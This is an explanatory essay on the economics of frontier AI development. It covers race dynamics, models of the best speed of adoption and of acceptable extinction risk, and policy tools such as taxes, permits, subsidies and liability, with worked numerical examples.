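A US limit on the pace of AI development would not bind developers in China. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay that disputes the usual comparison of AI development to an arms race, quotes the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner's view that an international treaty on safety seems "fanciful". Amodei rules out letting authoritarian states build powerful AI first, and wants to keep US export controls while seeking agreement with China on safety. The US and Chinese governments have taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

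Governments have much the same incentives as companies. A country that slows down bears the losses from the delay, while people everywhere benefit from the lower risk. It may also fear that a rival will gain a military advantage. In *The Suicide Region*, Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up while acknowledging the danger, when investors facing great uncertainty normally wait. Tan models this as a race in which each side fears the other will move first.

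Dasdan (2025) argues in a preliminary paper, *The Tragedy of Productivity*, that restraint in AI is harder to agree on than nuclear arms control, partly because governments would struggle to verify it. The paper's main evidence is the rapid growth in drone use by Russia and Ukraine, but two countries already at war are a poor guide to what others might agree to in peacetime. Arbel and Tokson (2026) reject the premise in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that the United States and China are not really in a race and that it would not be worth running. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might apply to the two countries, in which case each could hold back for fear of setting off a race. That would require each to see the other's progress, but governments hide military projects more carefully than companies hide products.

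Gan's figures allow a rough estimate of what a national rule could do alone. If one of the three developers were foreign and kept racing while the two domestic ones cut their research share to 0.06%, the overall risk would fall from 75% to about 39%, with the foreign developer still contributing a third of the original hazard. But the foreign developer would finish the takeoff period in 18 months, more than four years before the others. The value of the domestic rule would then depend on what the foreign developer's government did with that lead, which the model does not cover.

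## How fast AI should be developed when both benefits and harms spill over

Developing AI faster brings forward both its external benefits and its external costs, so a large external cost alone doesn't show that developers are moving too fast. Similarly, the external cost alone couldn't determine the right tax in the earlier example, because a benefit to outsiders could make a subsidy the right policy instead.

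The benefits and harms are also uncertain. Suppose that releasing a model six months early would bring outsiders between $10 billion and $50 billion in benefits, from new medicines and safer software, and between $5 billion and $60 billion in harm. The net effect could be anything from a gain of $45 billion to a loss of $50 billion. A government with only these estimates could not tell whether to speed up the developer or slow it down.

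Waiting may reduce uncertainty about AI's benefits and harms, because people learn more about a technology over time. Economists who have modelled how long to wait reach answers ranging from decades of caution to almost immediate release, mostly because they differ on a few assumptions.

### Why gradual adoption can be best

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, such as banking and education.

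1. Each sector starts with an old technology and can switch to a new one whose productivity grows faster.
2. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation that weakens democracy. They call this discovery a disaster, and nobody knows at the start whether it will come.
3. If it comes, every sector using the new technology does damage in proportion to that technology's productivity. Some sectors can switch back, but others are stuck. Schools, for example, might be unable to get rid of chatbots that they found were harming students.
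4. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that there won't be one.

A sector that has not yet switched cannot get stuck, so waiting has a value. The sector should switch once

extra output this year > chance of disaster this year × chance of getting stuck × loss from being stuck

Sectors that could do little damage pass this test first. The others follow as confidence grows, so adoption starts slowly and then speeds up.

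In the main example, the new technology has a 20% chance of being harmful, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. Half the sectors that have switched to it cannot switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year. The table applies the paper's formula to two growth rates for the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Remaining chance that the technology is harmful | Sectors that should have switched, 2.6% growth | Sectors that should have switched, 3.8% growth |
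|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

The faster-growing technology starts to be adopted slightly earlier because its advantage over the old one appears sooner, but it spreads much more slowly. The slower spread is surprising because a better technology would seem to be worth adopting sooner.

One reason is that damage grows along with productivity. At the paper's discount rate of 4%, a loss that starts at $1 a year has a present value of $71 (1 ÷ 0.014) if it grows by 2.6% a year, and $500 (1 ÷ 0.002) if it grows by 3.8%. Being stuck with a harmful technology is therefore about seven times as costly in the second case. The other reason is that most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up only a small part of them.

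The result holds only if the damage after a disaster exceeds the technology's benefits. If the damage is smaller, faster growth can be a reason to adopt sooner. The case for gradual adoption is also more convincing than any particular timetable. The long timetable assumes that the two technologies start out equally productive, so waiting forgoes no benefits at first. If the new one were already 50% more productive, then by the same formula 12% of sectors should switch immediately, and all of them within about 29 years at 2.6% growth.

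### Why one rule for all sectors falls short

Companies bear only part of the damage in this model, so they usually adopt the technology too early. They may also adopt it for different uses in the wrong order. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms.

Suppose that after a disaster, AI would do damage worth four times output in social media and twice output in accounting. Social media companies would bear 30% of the damage in their sector, and accounting firms 90% in theirs. With the paper's other figures, the right tax on AI at the start is 100% of output in social media and 7% in accounting. After 20 years without a disaster, the rates fall to 42% and 3%.

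A single tax would raise costs equally in both sectors. Social media companies would still switch to AI first because they would bear less of the damage, but society would be better off if accountants switched first.

A separate tax for each sector would solve this, but the government would need to know the damage in every one. A simpler policy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-damage sectors use the technology freely and bars the others until a set date. They prove that some policy of this kind improves on leaving companies alone, and find that combining it with a single tax generally works better than either alone. These results support rules based on how people use AI, with stricter limits where mistakes would be hard to undo.

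### When people learn about harm by using AI

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate regardless of how much they use the technology. In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only if they use AI.

His model has two periods. Suppose full use of AI is worth $100 billion per period but does $300 billion of damage per period if AI proves harmful. The chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of possible uses that people have adopted. Second-period gains count for 90% of their value.

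If there is a 35% chance that AI is harmful, full use in the first period has an expected loss of $5 billion (100 − 0.35 × 300). But it reveals whether AI is safe. There is a 65% chance that it is, and then people keep using it and gain another $100 billion. That possible gain is worth $58.5 billion today (0.9 × 0.65 × 100), so full use has an expected value of $53.5 billion, provided people can stop if they discover harm.

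If people can't stop using the technology, full use loses $9.5 billion over the two periods. The best choice is then to adopt 46% of possible uses at first, which gives people a fair chance of finding any harm while limiting how much of it they can't stop. The table gives the best level of first-period use in each case, assuming lab tests detect 80% of harmful technologies.

| How people learn, and whether they can stop | 25% chance of harm | 35% chance of harm |
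|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 0% |
| By use, can stop | 100% | 100% |
| By use, cannot stop | 78% | 46% |
| In the lab, can stop | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab, cannot stop | 0% | 0% |

The two papers differ because they make different assumptions about how people learn whether AI is harmful. If the chance of harm is 35% and people can stop using AI, the best level of early use is 0% when a lab can find the harm and 100% when only use can reveal it. The best level also depends on whether people can stop.

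Each assumption fits some harms better than others. Developers can test in a lab whether a model helps people build weapons, but Gans points out that these tests may miss effects that depend on how people respond. AI might discourage students at first and later give them better ways to learn, and a short trial would miss the later benefit.

If harms of this kind are reversible, the model supports early release, close monitoring and the power to withdraw a product quickly. A company can withdraw a chatbot that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall open weights that people have downloaded, so the case for testing open weights before release is stronger. Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as misinformation and job losses. Learning by use is a poor way to discover catastrophic risks, because there may be no clear sign of them before the harm occurs.

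### Growth against survival

The economist Charles Jones, in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), asks how much risk of human extinction would be worth accepting for faster growth. In his first model, AI raises income by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% risk of killing everyone. Using it for another year is worthwhile as long as

yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth in income

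He measures the value of a year of life in years of average consumption. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average annual consumption is about $40,000, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. A 1% risk is then equivalent to losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% risk is equivalent to losing 12%, so it would be best to stop immediately.

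As people get richer, extra income matters less to them and staying alive matters more. With a 1% risk, they should stop once a year of life is worth 10 years of consumption. How soon that happens depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses value. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

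When γ is 1, the value of a year of life is 6 + ln c, where c is income as a multiple of today's. It reaches 10 when ln c = 4, so income must grow 55-fold. At 10% growth a year, this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.01 × 40), or 67%. When γ is 2, the value is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when income is only 1.57 times today's.

| γ | Years of AI use | Growth in income | Total risk of extinction |
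|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57-fold | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27-fold | 2% |

Jones says these yearly risks are "completely made up", but the calculation is useful because it shows how much the answer depends on them. Even when γ is 1, raising the risk from 1% to 2% changes the answer from decades of AI use to none, so better estimates of the danger would be very valuable.

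The acceptable risk is higher if AI also helps people live longer. In a second model, the whole risk comes at once when people adopt AI. With a γ of 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9% for 10% growth, and only 7.1% for infinite income. If AI also doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the highest acceptable risk for 10% growth rises to 29%.

Longer lives make so much difference because extra income loses value to people much faster than extra years do. At a constant level of wellbeing, with future years discounted at 1% and a yearly death rate of 1%, a life is worth 50 years of wellbeing (1 ÷ 0.02). Halving the death rate raises this to about 67 years (1 ÷ 0.015). A 75% chance of 67 years is worth the same as 50 years for certain, so halving the death rate would by itself justify a risk of up to 25%.

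Jones leaves out the possibility that safety research could reduce the risk during a delay. Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* to include this possibility, and in corrected calculations published in 2025, some pause is best in certain cases. Jones also gives a 10% chance of extinction the same weight as the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, which would lower the acceptable risk.

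### How much to spend on reducing the risk

In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that AI development will go ahead and asks how much is worth spending to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. On that basis, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

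The right amount to spend also depends on how much safety the money buys. A rough version of his calculation multiplies three cautious figures:

- a 1% increase in spending lowers the risk by 0.01%;
- the risk is 1%;
- the rest of an average American's life is worth 180 years of consumption.

The product, 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, is 1.8%, so spending at least that share of national income on safety could be justified. The full model gives 15.8% a year for ten years in its main case, and an average of 8.1% over 10 million simulations with different assumptions. These figures exclude future generations. Including one future generation the size of today's population raises the main case to 29.5%.

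In about a third of the simulations, the best amount to spend on reducing the risk is zero, because the risk is low or money does little to reduce it. In the main case, spending a full year's national income would remove half of the risk that money can remove. If it removed only a tenth, the best amount would be zero. Nobody has measured this share for AI safety research. Even 1% of US output is almost $300 billion a year, and researchers might struggle to use that much well.

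Shulman and Thornley also argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies far more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future. Because safety research is a public good, this argument supports funding it publicly even if the government does nothing to change the speed of AI development. Jones suggests studying whether a tax on AI chips should fund the research.

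### The cost of delay

About 170,000 people die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) argues that AI far more capable than people might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and ageing, so delaying it could also lead to deaths. He compares building such AI to having risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal.

His simplest calculation assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if they stayed as healthy as 20-year-olds. Launching superintelligence then raises life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below about 97%, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years averages out to 42 years, more than the current 40. If people would gain only 20 extra years, the limit falls to 33%.

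These figures compare launching now with never launching. A delay can be better than both if safety research is making progress. Suppose the risk is 20% today and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year cuts the risk by 2 percentage points. But about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them, or 2% of everyone, would have survived an immediate launch. The two effects roughly cancel, and Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of eight months. With an initial risk of 50%, it gives 9.4 years.

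The short delay depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence would give people only 20 extra years, the same formula puts the best delay at almost 11 years for the 20% risk. If narrower medical AI could extend lives without the same danger, there would also be less reason to hurry with more general systems.

Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. He is attracted to moving quickly until superintelligence is available and then pausing briefly before wide release, because researchers will learn most about safety once they can study the actual system. He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development into secret or military projects, or become permanent. Given the competition described earlier, a developer might be unable to pause without losing its lead, so the plan may depend on an agreement made in advance.

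### Whether to count future generations

People not yet born are third parties to every decision about AI, and they cannot bargain with anyone. Bostrom deliberately considers only people now alive. If future people count equally, a delay usually does much less harm than extinction. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at today's population, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 10,000 years of human life, so even a delay of centuries could be worthwhile. Bostrom argued in 2003 that this reasoning could justify very long delays.

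Jones finds an exception when AI lengthens lives. With a γ of 2, a very low discount rate lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI brings only infinite income, and raises it from 30% to 91% if AI also halves the death rate, because longer lives permanently increase the number of people alive. But in his model, people who reject AI never get longer lives another way. If medicine or safer AI could provide them a century later, rejecting a dangerous system would deprive future generations of much less.

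In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström also argues that most people would refuse anything like these gambles, even in exchange for a life of 1,000 years, and that developers should not build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Life expectancy calculations cannot answer this objection, because they measure what people would gain from the gamble, not whether they agreed to it. Bostrom accepts that the old and the sick have more reason to hurry than the young and healthy. A developer that chooses the speed therefore makes the choice for people who would have decided differently.

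### Externality or ignorance

Some critics say that externalities are the wrong way to think about AI. They argue that every technology both helps and harms outsiders, and that a developer whose model could kill everyone would die too. In their view, the real problem is that nobody can predict what AI will do, so governments should study its effects instead of taxing AI.

External costs are not unique to AI. Research has usually been worth more to society than to the companies that pay for it, which is a reason to expect net external benefits from most new technology. But past averages are weak evidence about an invention that might cause human extinction. Markus Academy's (2023) notes on a lecture by Jones contrast AI with nuclear technology because AI combines a risk of extinction with very large potential benefits. AI's external benefits and external costs could therefore both be unusually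 large.

The claim that developers share the danger is weaker. In the earlier race example, a developer counted only $10 billion of a total expected loss of more than $1 trillion. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that it could be rational for humanity as a whole to accept risks of a few percent, but that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even larger ones.

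Developers' ignorance of how much harm their models will do is a problem that needs a different remedy. Suppose a developer would gain $20 billion by releasing a model that will do $50 billion of harm, but the developer currently expects only $10 billion of harm.

| | Expects $10 billion of harm | Knows the harm is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Pays for a tenth of the harm | Releases, expecting to pay $1 billion | Releases, expecting to pay $5 billion |
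| Pays for all of the harm | Releases, expecting to pay $10 billion | Does not release |

Better information alone would not prevent this release, and neither would making the developer pay for all the harm afterwards. An upfront tax of $50 billion would prevent it even if the developer misjudged the danger, but the government would have to know how large the harm would be. If nobody knows, research and testing have to come first.

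Harms that developers fail to foresee often fall on other people. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) reports that the fallout seriously exposed more than a thousand people to radiation. Much of this unforeseen harm fell on people other than the designers.

An externality can also leave a developer with little reason to learn how much harm its model would do. In the example, a test that revealed the full harm could save society $30 billion by preventing the release. A developer that had to pay for all the harm would avoid that loss, so it would have a reason to pay for a test if it suspected that its $10 billion estimate was too low. A developer that had to pay for only a tenth of the harm would release the model even after learning the full amount, so it would gain nothing from the test.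 Governments may therefore have to fund or require tests even if developers' ignorance is the main danger.

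## Taxes, charges and subsidies

A tax office cannot measure the harm an AI system does to outsiders, so a corrective tax has to fall on something the office can measure, such as electricity or computing power. The tax works well only if this tax base rises with the harm. Faivre and Cen add that the tax office must be able to check the base against records and that the taxpayer must be able to reduce it.

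### Which tax bases rise with the harm

| Tax base | Harms that rise with it | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Strain on the grid and, roughly, pollution | Ignores what people use the computers for |
| Computing power | The same harms and, roughly, the danger from more capable models | Developers keep getting more from the same computing power |
| Tokens sold | Some harms from everyday use | Misses training, and models that people run themselves |
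| Revenue | Some harms from popular paid products | Misses free services and open models |
| Profit | Almost none | Several leading developers have no profit |

Electricity use is the easiest to tax because utilities already meter it, but it is an imprecise measure even of pollution. Bornstein and Bedi describe a proposed tax of 5.2 cents per kilowatt-hour on data centres. Like Virginia's smaller tax, it would apply the same rate to clean and dirty power.

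Computing power is the tax base most closely tied to frontier risk, since models trained with more of it are usually more capable. But the link weakens as developers learn to do more with less computing power, which a tax would encourage. Bornstein and Bedi argue that US limits on chip exports pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek to become more efficient in this way, and it matched frontier models at a fraction of the usual cost. These efficiency gains save electricity without making a capable model less dangerous.

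A token tax falls on the text that a model processes or produces. Suppose a fraudster spends $5 on tokens for a scam that costs its victims $50,000. A 20% tax adds $1 to the fraudster's costs, which is too little to deter the scam. A hospital that spends $5 on tokens to find a software flaw pays the same $1. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubts that a tax office could define a token. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes*, think a tax office could enforce the tax in stages, first checking token counts from outside, then applying standard rates, and finally inspecting the systems.

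Revenue and profit are poor measures of how much harm AI does. Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on their profits would currently cost them nothing, however dangerous their models were.

A tax on exceptional profits might still slow a race. In the earlier example of three developers, the winner's prize was $3 trillion of the industry's $6 trillion value, and a developer would delay by a month only if that cut the hazard by at least 8.25%. If the government took half the prize, this threshold would fall to 5.75% under Gan's formula. A flat tax on all profits would not change the threshold, because it would shrink the prize and everything else in proportion.

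### Why frontier risk differs from carbon

Millions of companies and households emit carbon dioxide, and a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. A carbon tax lets each emitter decide how to cut back, without the government having to examine any of them. Critics of taxes on frontier training point out that, by contrast, only a handful of companies train frontier models, and that the first to reach a new capability may create most of the added risk.

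A tax set at the average harm of a training run can lead every developer to make the wrong decision. Suppose five developers each use the same computing power to train a similar model. The first adds $10 billion of expected harm, and each of the four followers adds $1 billion. The average is $2.8 billion, so the government taxes each training run by that amount. The first developer expects to gain $5 billion, so it pays the tax and goes ahead despite the $10 billion of harm. Each follower expects to gain only $2 billion, so the tax stops it, even though its model would add just $1 billion of harm.

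A better tax would apply only to models near or beyond the current frontier, and would increase the further a model went beyond it. The tax office would then have to predict how capable a model would be. Because there are so few frontier developers, a government could examine each one directly, which removes much of the advantage of a tax.

The objection can also be overstated, because followers add to the danger. They push the leader to hurry, and a follower that publishes its model's weights makes the capability impossible to withdraw.

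### Correcting harm, sharing gains and funding oversight

Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on AI can correct harmful activity, redistribute gains and costs, and pay for oversight. A tax base closer to the harm strengthens the case for the tax as a corrective, while one closer to profits strengthens the case for it as a way to share gains or fund regulators.

They apply this to several harms, suggesting taxes on electricity and water for the strain that data centres put on local supplies. A charge on companies' use of AI, or on their profits from it, could replace lost payroll tax. For the risks of very large models, they suggest taxes on exceptional profits but concede that these do not distinguish good uses from bad ones.

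A tax that funds oversight doesn't need to match the harm, and it could be small. According to Faivre and Cen, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation could receive up to $10 million in fiscal 2026. A 0.1% levy on the roughly $14 billion that consumers worldwide paid for AI in 2025 would have raised about $14 million. Tax bills also have a political advantage in the United States because Congress can pass them with a simple majority through budget reconciliation.

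Most proposals made in 2026 would raise or share money. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time tax that gives the public half the shares of leading AI companies, according to TaxProf Blog's *NY Times: How to Tax AI*. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a bill that would tax AI tokens and spend the revenue on housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care.

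Some proposals would tax something closely linked to a harm, but for purposes other than reducing that harm. Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed a tax on data centres' energy use, and wants taxes on AI to help pay for health care, jobs and education (CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes*). Senator Ron Wyden's plan, in a white paper from the Senate Finance Committee (2026), would end federal tax incentives for data centres and add a new tax to provide "a consistent revenue stream" to help the workers and communities most affected. The economist Simon Johnson, however, called a tax on computing power a sensible way to "slow down automation" (quoted in Cato Institute, 2026).

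Of the 34 possible taxes Ramzanali lists, only about eight fall on something close to a possible external cost: data centres' electricity, emissions and water, surveillance data and advertising, and robots, layoffs and displaced workers. The taxes on robots, layoffs and displaced workers would correct an externality only if layoffs have external costs, which economists dispute. Most of the other 26 fall on sales, property, equipment, revenue, profits or wealth. None of the 34 is a charge on cyberattacks or on training a dangerous model.

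Raising money can be a good reason to tax AI. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, calculates that two-thirds of US federal revenue comes from taxes on labour, and Ramzanali puts the share at about three-quarters. If AI replaced many workers, the government would need another source of revenue. The right tax rate would then depend on how much money the government needed, so an estimate of AI's external costs would not help to set it. Gordon and Patel, in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, complain that lawmakers have started asking "which tax?" before settling what the tax is for.

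### When sellers have market power

Suppose one company sells the service, instead of the many competing sellers in the opening example, and its cost is still 20 dollars a unit. To sell one more unit, it has to lower its price on all of them, so the extra revenue is 100 − 2Q. The company stops adding units when this revenue equals 20 dollars, at 40 units and a price of 60 dollars. The best quantity, counting the 30 dollars of harm per unit, is 50 units, so the monopolist already sells too little.

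A tax of 30 dollars a unit raises the monopolist's cost to 50 dollars a unit, and sales fall to 25 units. The net gain to society falls from 1,200 dollars to about 938. The best policy in this example is a subsidy of 20 dollars a unit, even though every unit harms outsiders. James Buchanan argued in 1969 that a corrective tax on a monopolist can leave society worse off.

With several sellers, the result depends on how they compete. In the table, each seller chooses how much to sell and takes its rivals' sales as given.

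| Number of sellers | Units sold without a tax | Units sold with a tax of 30 | Tax that leads to 50 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 25 | −20 (a subsidy) |
| 2 | 53 | 33 | 5 |
| 5 | 67 | 42 | 20 |
| Many | 80 | 50 | 30 |

The card records showed that customers switch readily between AI providers, so frontier AI is probably not close to a monopoly. The losses at leading developers are weaker evidence of competition, because a company can charge well above the cost of serving each customer and still lose money overall because of its research spending. If a few developers came to dominate, the right tax would be lower, even if their models did the same harm.

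### Fixing the price or the quantity

A government can charge for each unit of a harmful activity or limit the number of units. If it knew exactly what the activity was worth to buyers, it could reach the same result either way. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when the government doesn't know this, the better choice depends on how quickly the harm from each extra unit rises as the activity grows.

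Suppose many companies again sell the service, but each unit turns out to be worth 10 dollars more or less to buyers than expected when the government set its policy. With a tax of 30 dollars, companies then sell 60 units if the value is higher and 40 if it is lower, while a cap keeps sales at 50. The table shows how far each policy falls short of the best outcome.

| Harm from each extra unit | Loss with a tax of 30 | Loss with a cap of 50 |
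|---|---|---|
| Always 30 dollars | 0 | 50 dollars |
| 30 dollars at the 50th unit, and rising by 3 dollars a unit | 112.50 dollars | 12.50 dollars |

A tax is better than a firm limit when each unit does the same harm, because sales should be able to rise if buyers value the service more. A limit is safer when harm rises steeply with the number of units sold, because a few extra units then do a lot of damage.

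Carbon emissions resemble the first row, since one data centre barely changes the damage done by the next tonne. A power grid close to its limit resembles the second row, and frontier AI may too if models become much more dangerous once they pass some level of ability. Nobody knows where that level is, but in Weitzman's basic model uncertainty about the harm itself does not favour either policy, because a mistake about it causes the same loss under both.

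### Tradable permits for computing power

A government can enforce a limit by issuing permits and letting companies trade them. Suppose two developers each use 100 units of computing power and the government issues 80 permits to each. The first can cut its use for $1 million a unit, and the second for $5 million. If each cuts 20 units, they spend $120 million between them. If the first cuts 40 units and sells its 20 spare permits to the second, the total spent on cuts is $40 million.

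Bornstein and Bedi propose a system of tradable permits for AI, to reduce emissions and to let academics and small companies profit from efficient methods. They note that leading carbon markets, including the European Union's and California's, give permits away so that companies have less reason to move somewhere with looser rules. Basing the permits on past use favours established companies, because newcomers have no past use to count. Benchmarking gives a company more permits as its output grows and rewards it for using less per unit of output. This protects growing companies, but the total number of permits can grow with them.

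Tradable permits suit carbon emissions better than the risks of frontier AI. A tonne of carbon has the same effect on the climate whichever company emits it, but one training run using 160 units of computing power may produce a more dangerous model than two runs using 80 each. Permits would tend to go to the highest bidder, which could well be the leading developer. A limit on the size of each run would address this concentration of computing power more directly.

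Bornstein and Bedi also suggest a deposit that a developer would pay before building a model and get back with interest if the model caused no safety problems within a set time. Unlike a tax on computing power, a deposit rewards the developer for making the model safer. It works only for harms that appear before the refund is due, and the government would have to define in advance what counts as a safety problem.

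### Taxes when there is a rival technology

A tax on one type of AI can push people towards another whose risks nobody has tested. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans, 2024) models two competing designs, each of which may prove harmful once people use it. Researchers choose which design to improve, and each industry chooses which to adopt.

Gans proves that taxing each design by its expected harm can lead both researchers and users to make the best choices. The proof requires a separate tax rate for each industry and a particular relationship between research effort and success. Sellers in the model also charge each industry its own price, so they have no reason to restrict sales as Buchanan's monopolist does.

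The result depends on taxing suspected harm as well as proven harm. Suppose design A is worth $20 to a user and does $12 of known harm, while design B is worth $10 and has a 40% chance of doing the same $12 of harm.

| | Design A | Design B |
|---|---|---|
| Net value to society | $8 | $5.20 |
| Value to the user if the government taxes only A, at $12 | $8 | $10 |
| Value to the user if it taxes both by expected harm | $8 | $5.20 |

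If the government taxes only the proven harm, the user switches to B and society loses $2.80. The government may find it politically difficult to tax a technology that has not yet caused harm. The government could instead set the charge on A below $10, which would also keep the user from switching.

Gans also finds that more research on a harmful design is sometimes best, because an improved version may be worth more than the damage it does. In those cases a tax does at least as well as a ban on using the design. If even an improved version would do more harm than good, the case for a ban is stronger. Gans ranks liability above taxes because, under liability, users of either design expect to pay for whatever harm that design turns out to do.

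### Paying developers to make AI safer

Subsidies can correct for external benefits, such as those of safety research, which protects people who did not pay for it. Arbel's *Catalytic Regulation* (2026) proposes a tax credit modelled on the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which encouraged US drug companies to work on rare diseases. These companies already had money, and the credit changed what they spent it on. Arbel thinks AI developers need a similar incentive, and says that OpenAI promised its safety team 20% of the computing power the company had secured but gave the team only 1% to 2%.

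The credit would have to be large to get a developer to fund research that mostly benefits others. In the earlier example, a safety method cost $30 million and saved each of five developers $10 million. A 20% credit would lower the cost to $24 million, which is still more than any one developer would save. The credit would have to cover more than two-thirds of the cost before a developer would fund the method alone. An ordinary tax credit is also worth little to companies that owe no tax, so the government would have to pay unprofitable developers the credit in cash.

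Companies might relabel ordinary research as safety work to claim a subsidy. Arbel replies that developers already have strong incentives to invest in more capable models, so diverting a modest subsidy would gain them little and could damage their reputation. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a company could still claim the subsidy for safety work it would have done anyway. Arbel and a co-author also propose audits, but auditors would have trouble telling safety research from capabilities research, since many safety tests mostly measure how capable a model is. Grants to independent researchers would avoid rewarding developers for work they had already planned.

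Another option is to let the inventor of a safety method patent it but require the inventor to license it for a modest fee. If each of the four rivals in the example paid $6 million, the inventor would collect $24 million in fees and save $10 million, for a total of $34 million against a cost of $30 million. Each rival would still gain $4 million, and the public would be spared $100 million of harm without spending anything. This would work only for patentable methods whose use by rivals is visible.

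Arbel would also reward safe products by favoring them in government purchasing and giving a tax credit to customers who choose certified AI services. Foreign developers could qualify too, much as foreign manufacturers redesigned appliances to meet US energy standards. But a customer credit makes AI cheaper, so people would use more of it, and any harm that certification missed would grow.

### Relocation, final cost and lost innovation

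Faivre and Cen warn that companies may lobby for exemptions, reorganise to stay below a threshold, or treat the tax as permission to continue the taxed activity. AI is also hard to define, and its electricity use is hard to separate from that of other computing. Critics of AI taxes focus on other risks, which Faivre and Cen acknowledge, that companies could move away, customers could end up paying the tax, and innovation could slow.

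Ostertag (2026) argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* that a tax on computing power would drive investment abroad. Irwin and colleagues answer that a token tax applies where people use AI, wherever the data centre is. A foreign developer selling to Americans would pay the same as a domestic one. But the tax would not cover the training of models for customers elsewhere.

How much relocation matters also depends on the harm. A tax meant to reduce local noise works if the data centre moves away, but moving does not reduce the damage from its carbon emissions or from a catastrophe.

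A company can pass a tax on to its customers. In the competitive example, the price rises by the full 30 dollars of the tax, and the monopolist raises its price by 15 dollars. Faivre and Cen reply that higher prices are part of how a corrective tax works, because they lead people to use less of the harmful product. This defense doesn't work for a tax meant to make AI companies share their gains, since their customers would pay much of it. A one-time tax on shares is harder to pass on because it doesn't raise the cost of serving another customer. It could still discourage investment if investors expected the government to repeat it.

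The concern about innovation is strongest for taxes meant to raise money. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in Brookings' *Future tax policy* that governments should distinguish AI services that people consume from AI that companies use to produce other things. Taxing the AI that companies use can push them towards less efficient methods. But if that AI harms outsiders, some reduction in its use is desirable.

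A corrective tax can be too high. In the opening example, where the correct tax is 30 dollars, a tax of 15 dollars would achieve three-quarters of the possible improvement, while a tax of 60 dollars would leave society no better off than no tax. When the harm is moderate and uncertain, a government therefore has reason to start with a low rate and raise it as evidence accumulates. That approach gives little protection against a catastrophe, which could happen before the government raises the rate.

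## Liability and insurance

A corrective tax requires an estimate of the harm before it happens, whereas under liability a court works out the amount afterwards and the company pays for the harm it has done. Suppose a developer can spend $3 million on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100 million accident from 10% to 5%. If the developer has to pay for accidents, the precaution reduces its expected damages by $5 million, so it will spend the $3 million. No official has to set a price or know that the precaution exists. Unlike tax revenue, the money goes directly to the victims.

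In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) argues that tort law, the law on compensating people for harm, should be the main way to govern frontier AI. He was responding to three researchers who saw tort law as a stopgap until governments write proper regulations.

### What negligence and strict liability make a developer count

Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. According to a post from the Institute for Law & AI, courts will probably ask whether an AI company followed well-established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to build that kind of system at all. The post compares this to a car crash case, where a court asks whether the driver was drunk, texting or speeding, but not whether driving a heavy SUV instead of a lighter car was worth the extra danger to others.

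Under strict liability, a company pays however careful it was. The law already applies this rule to people who blast with dynamite or keep a tiger, as Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*

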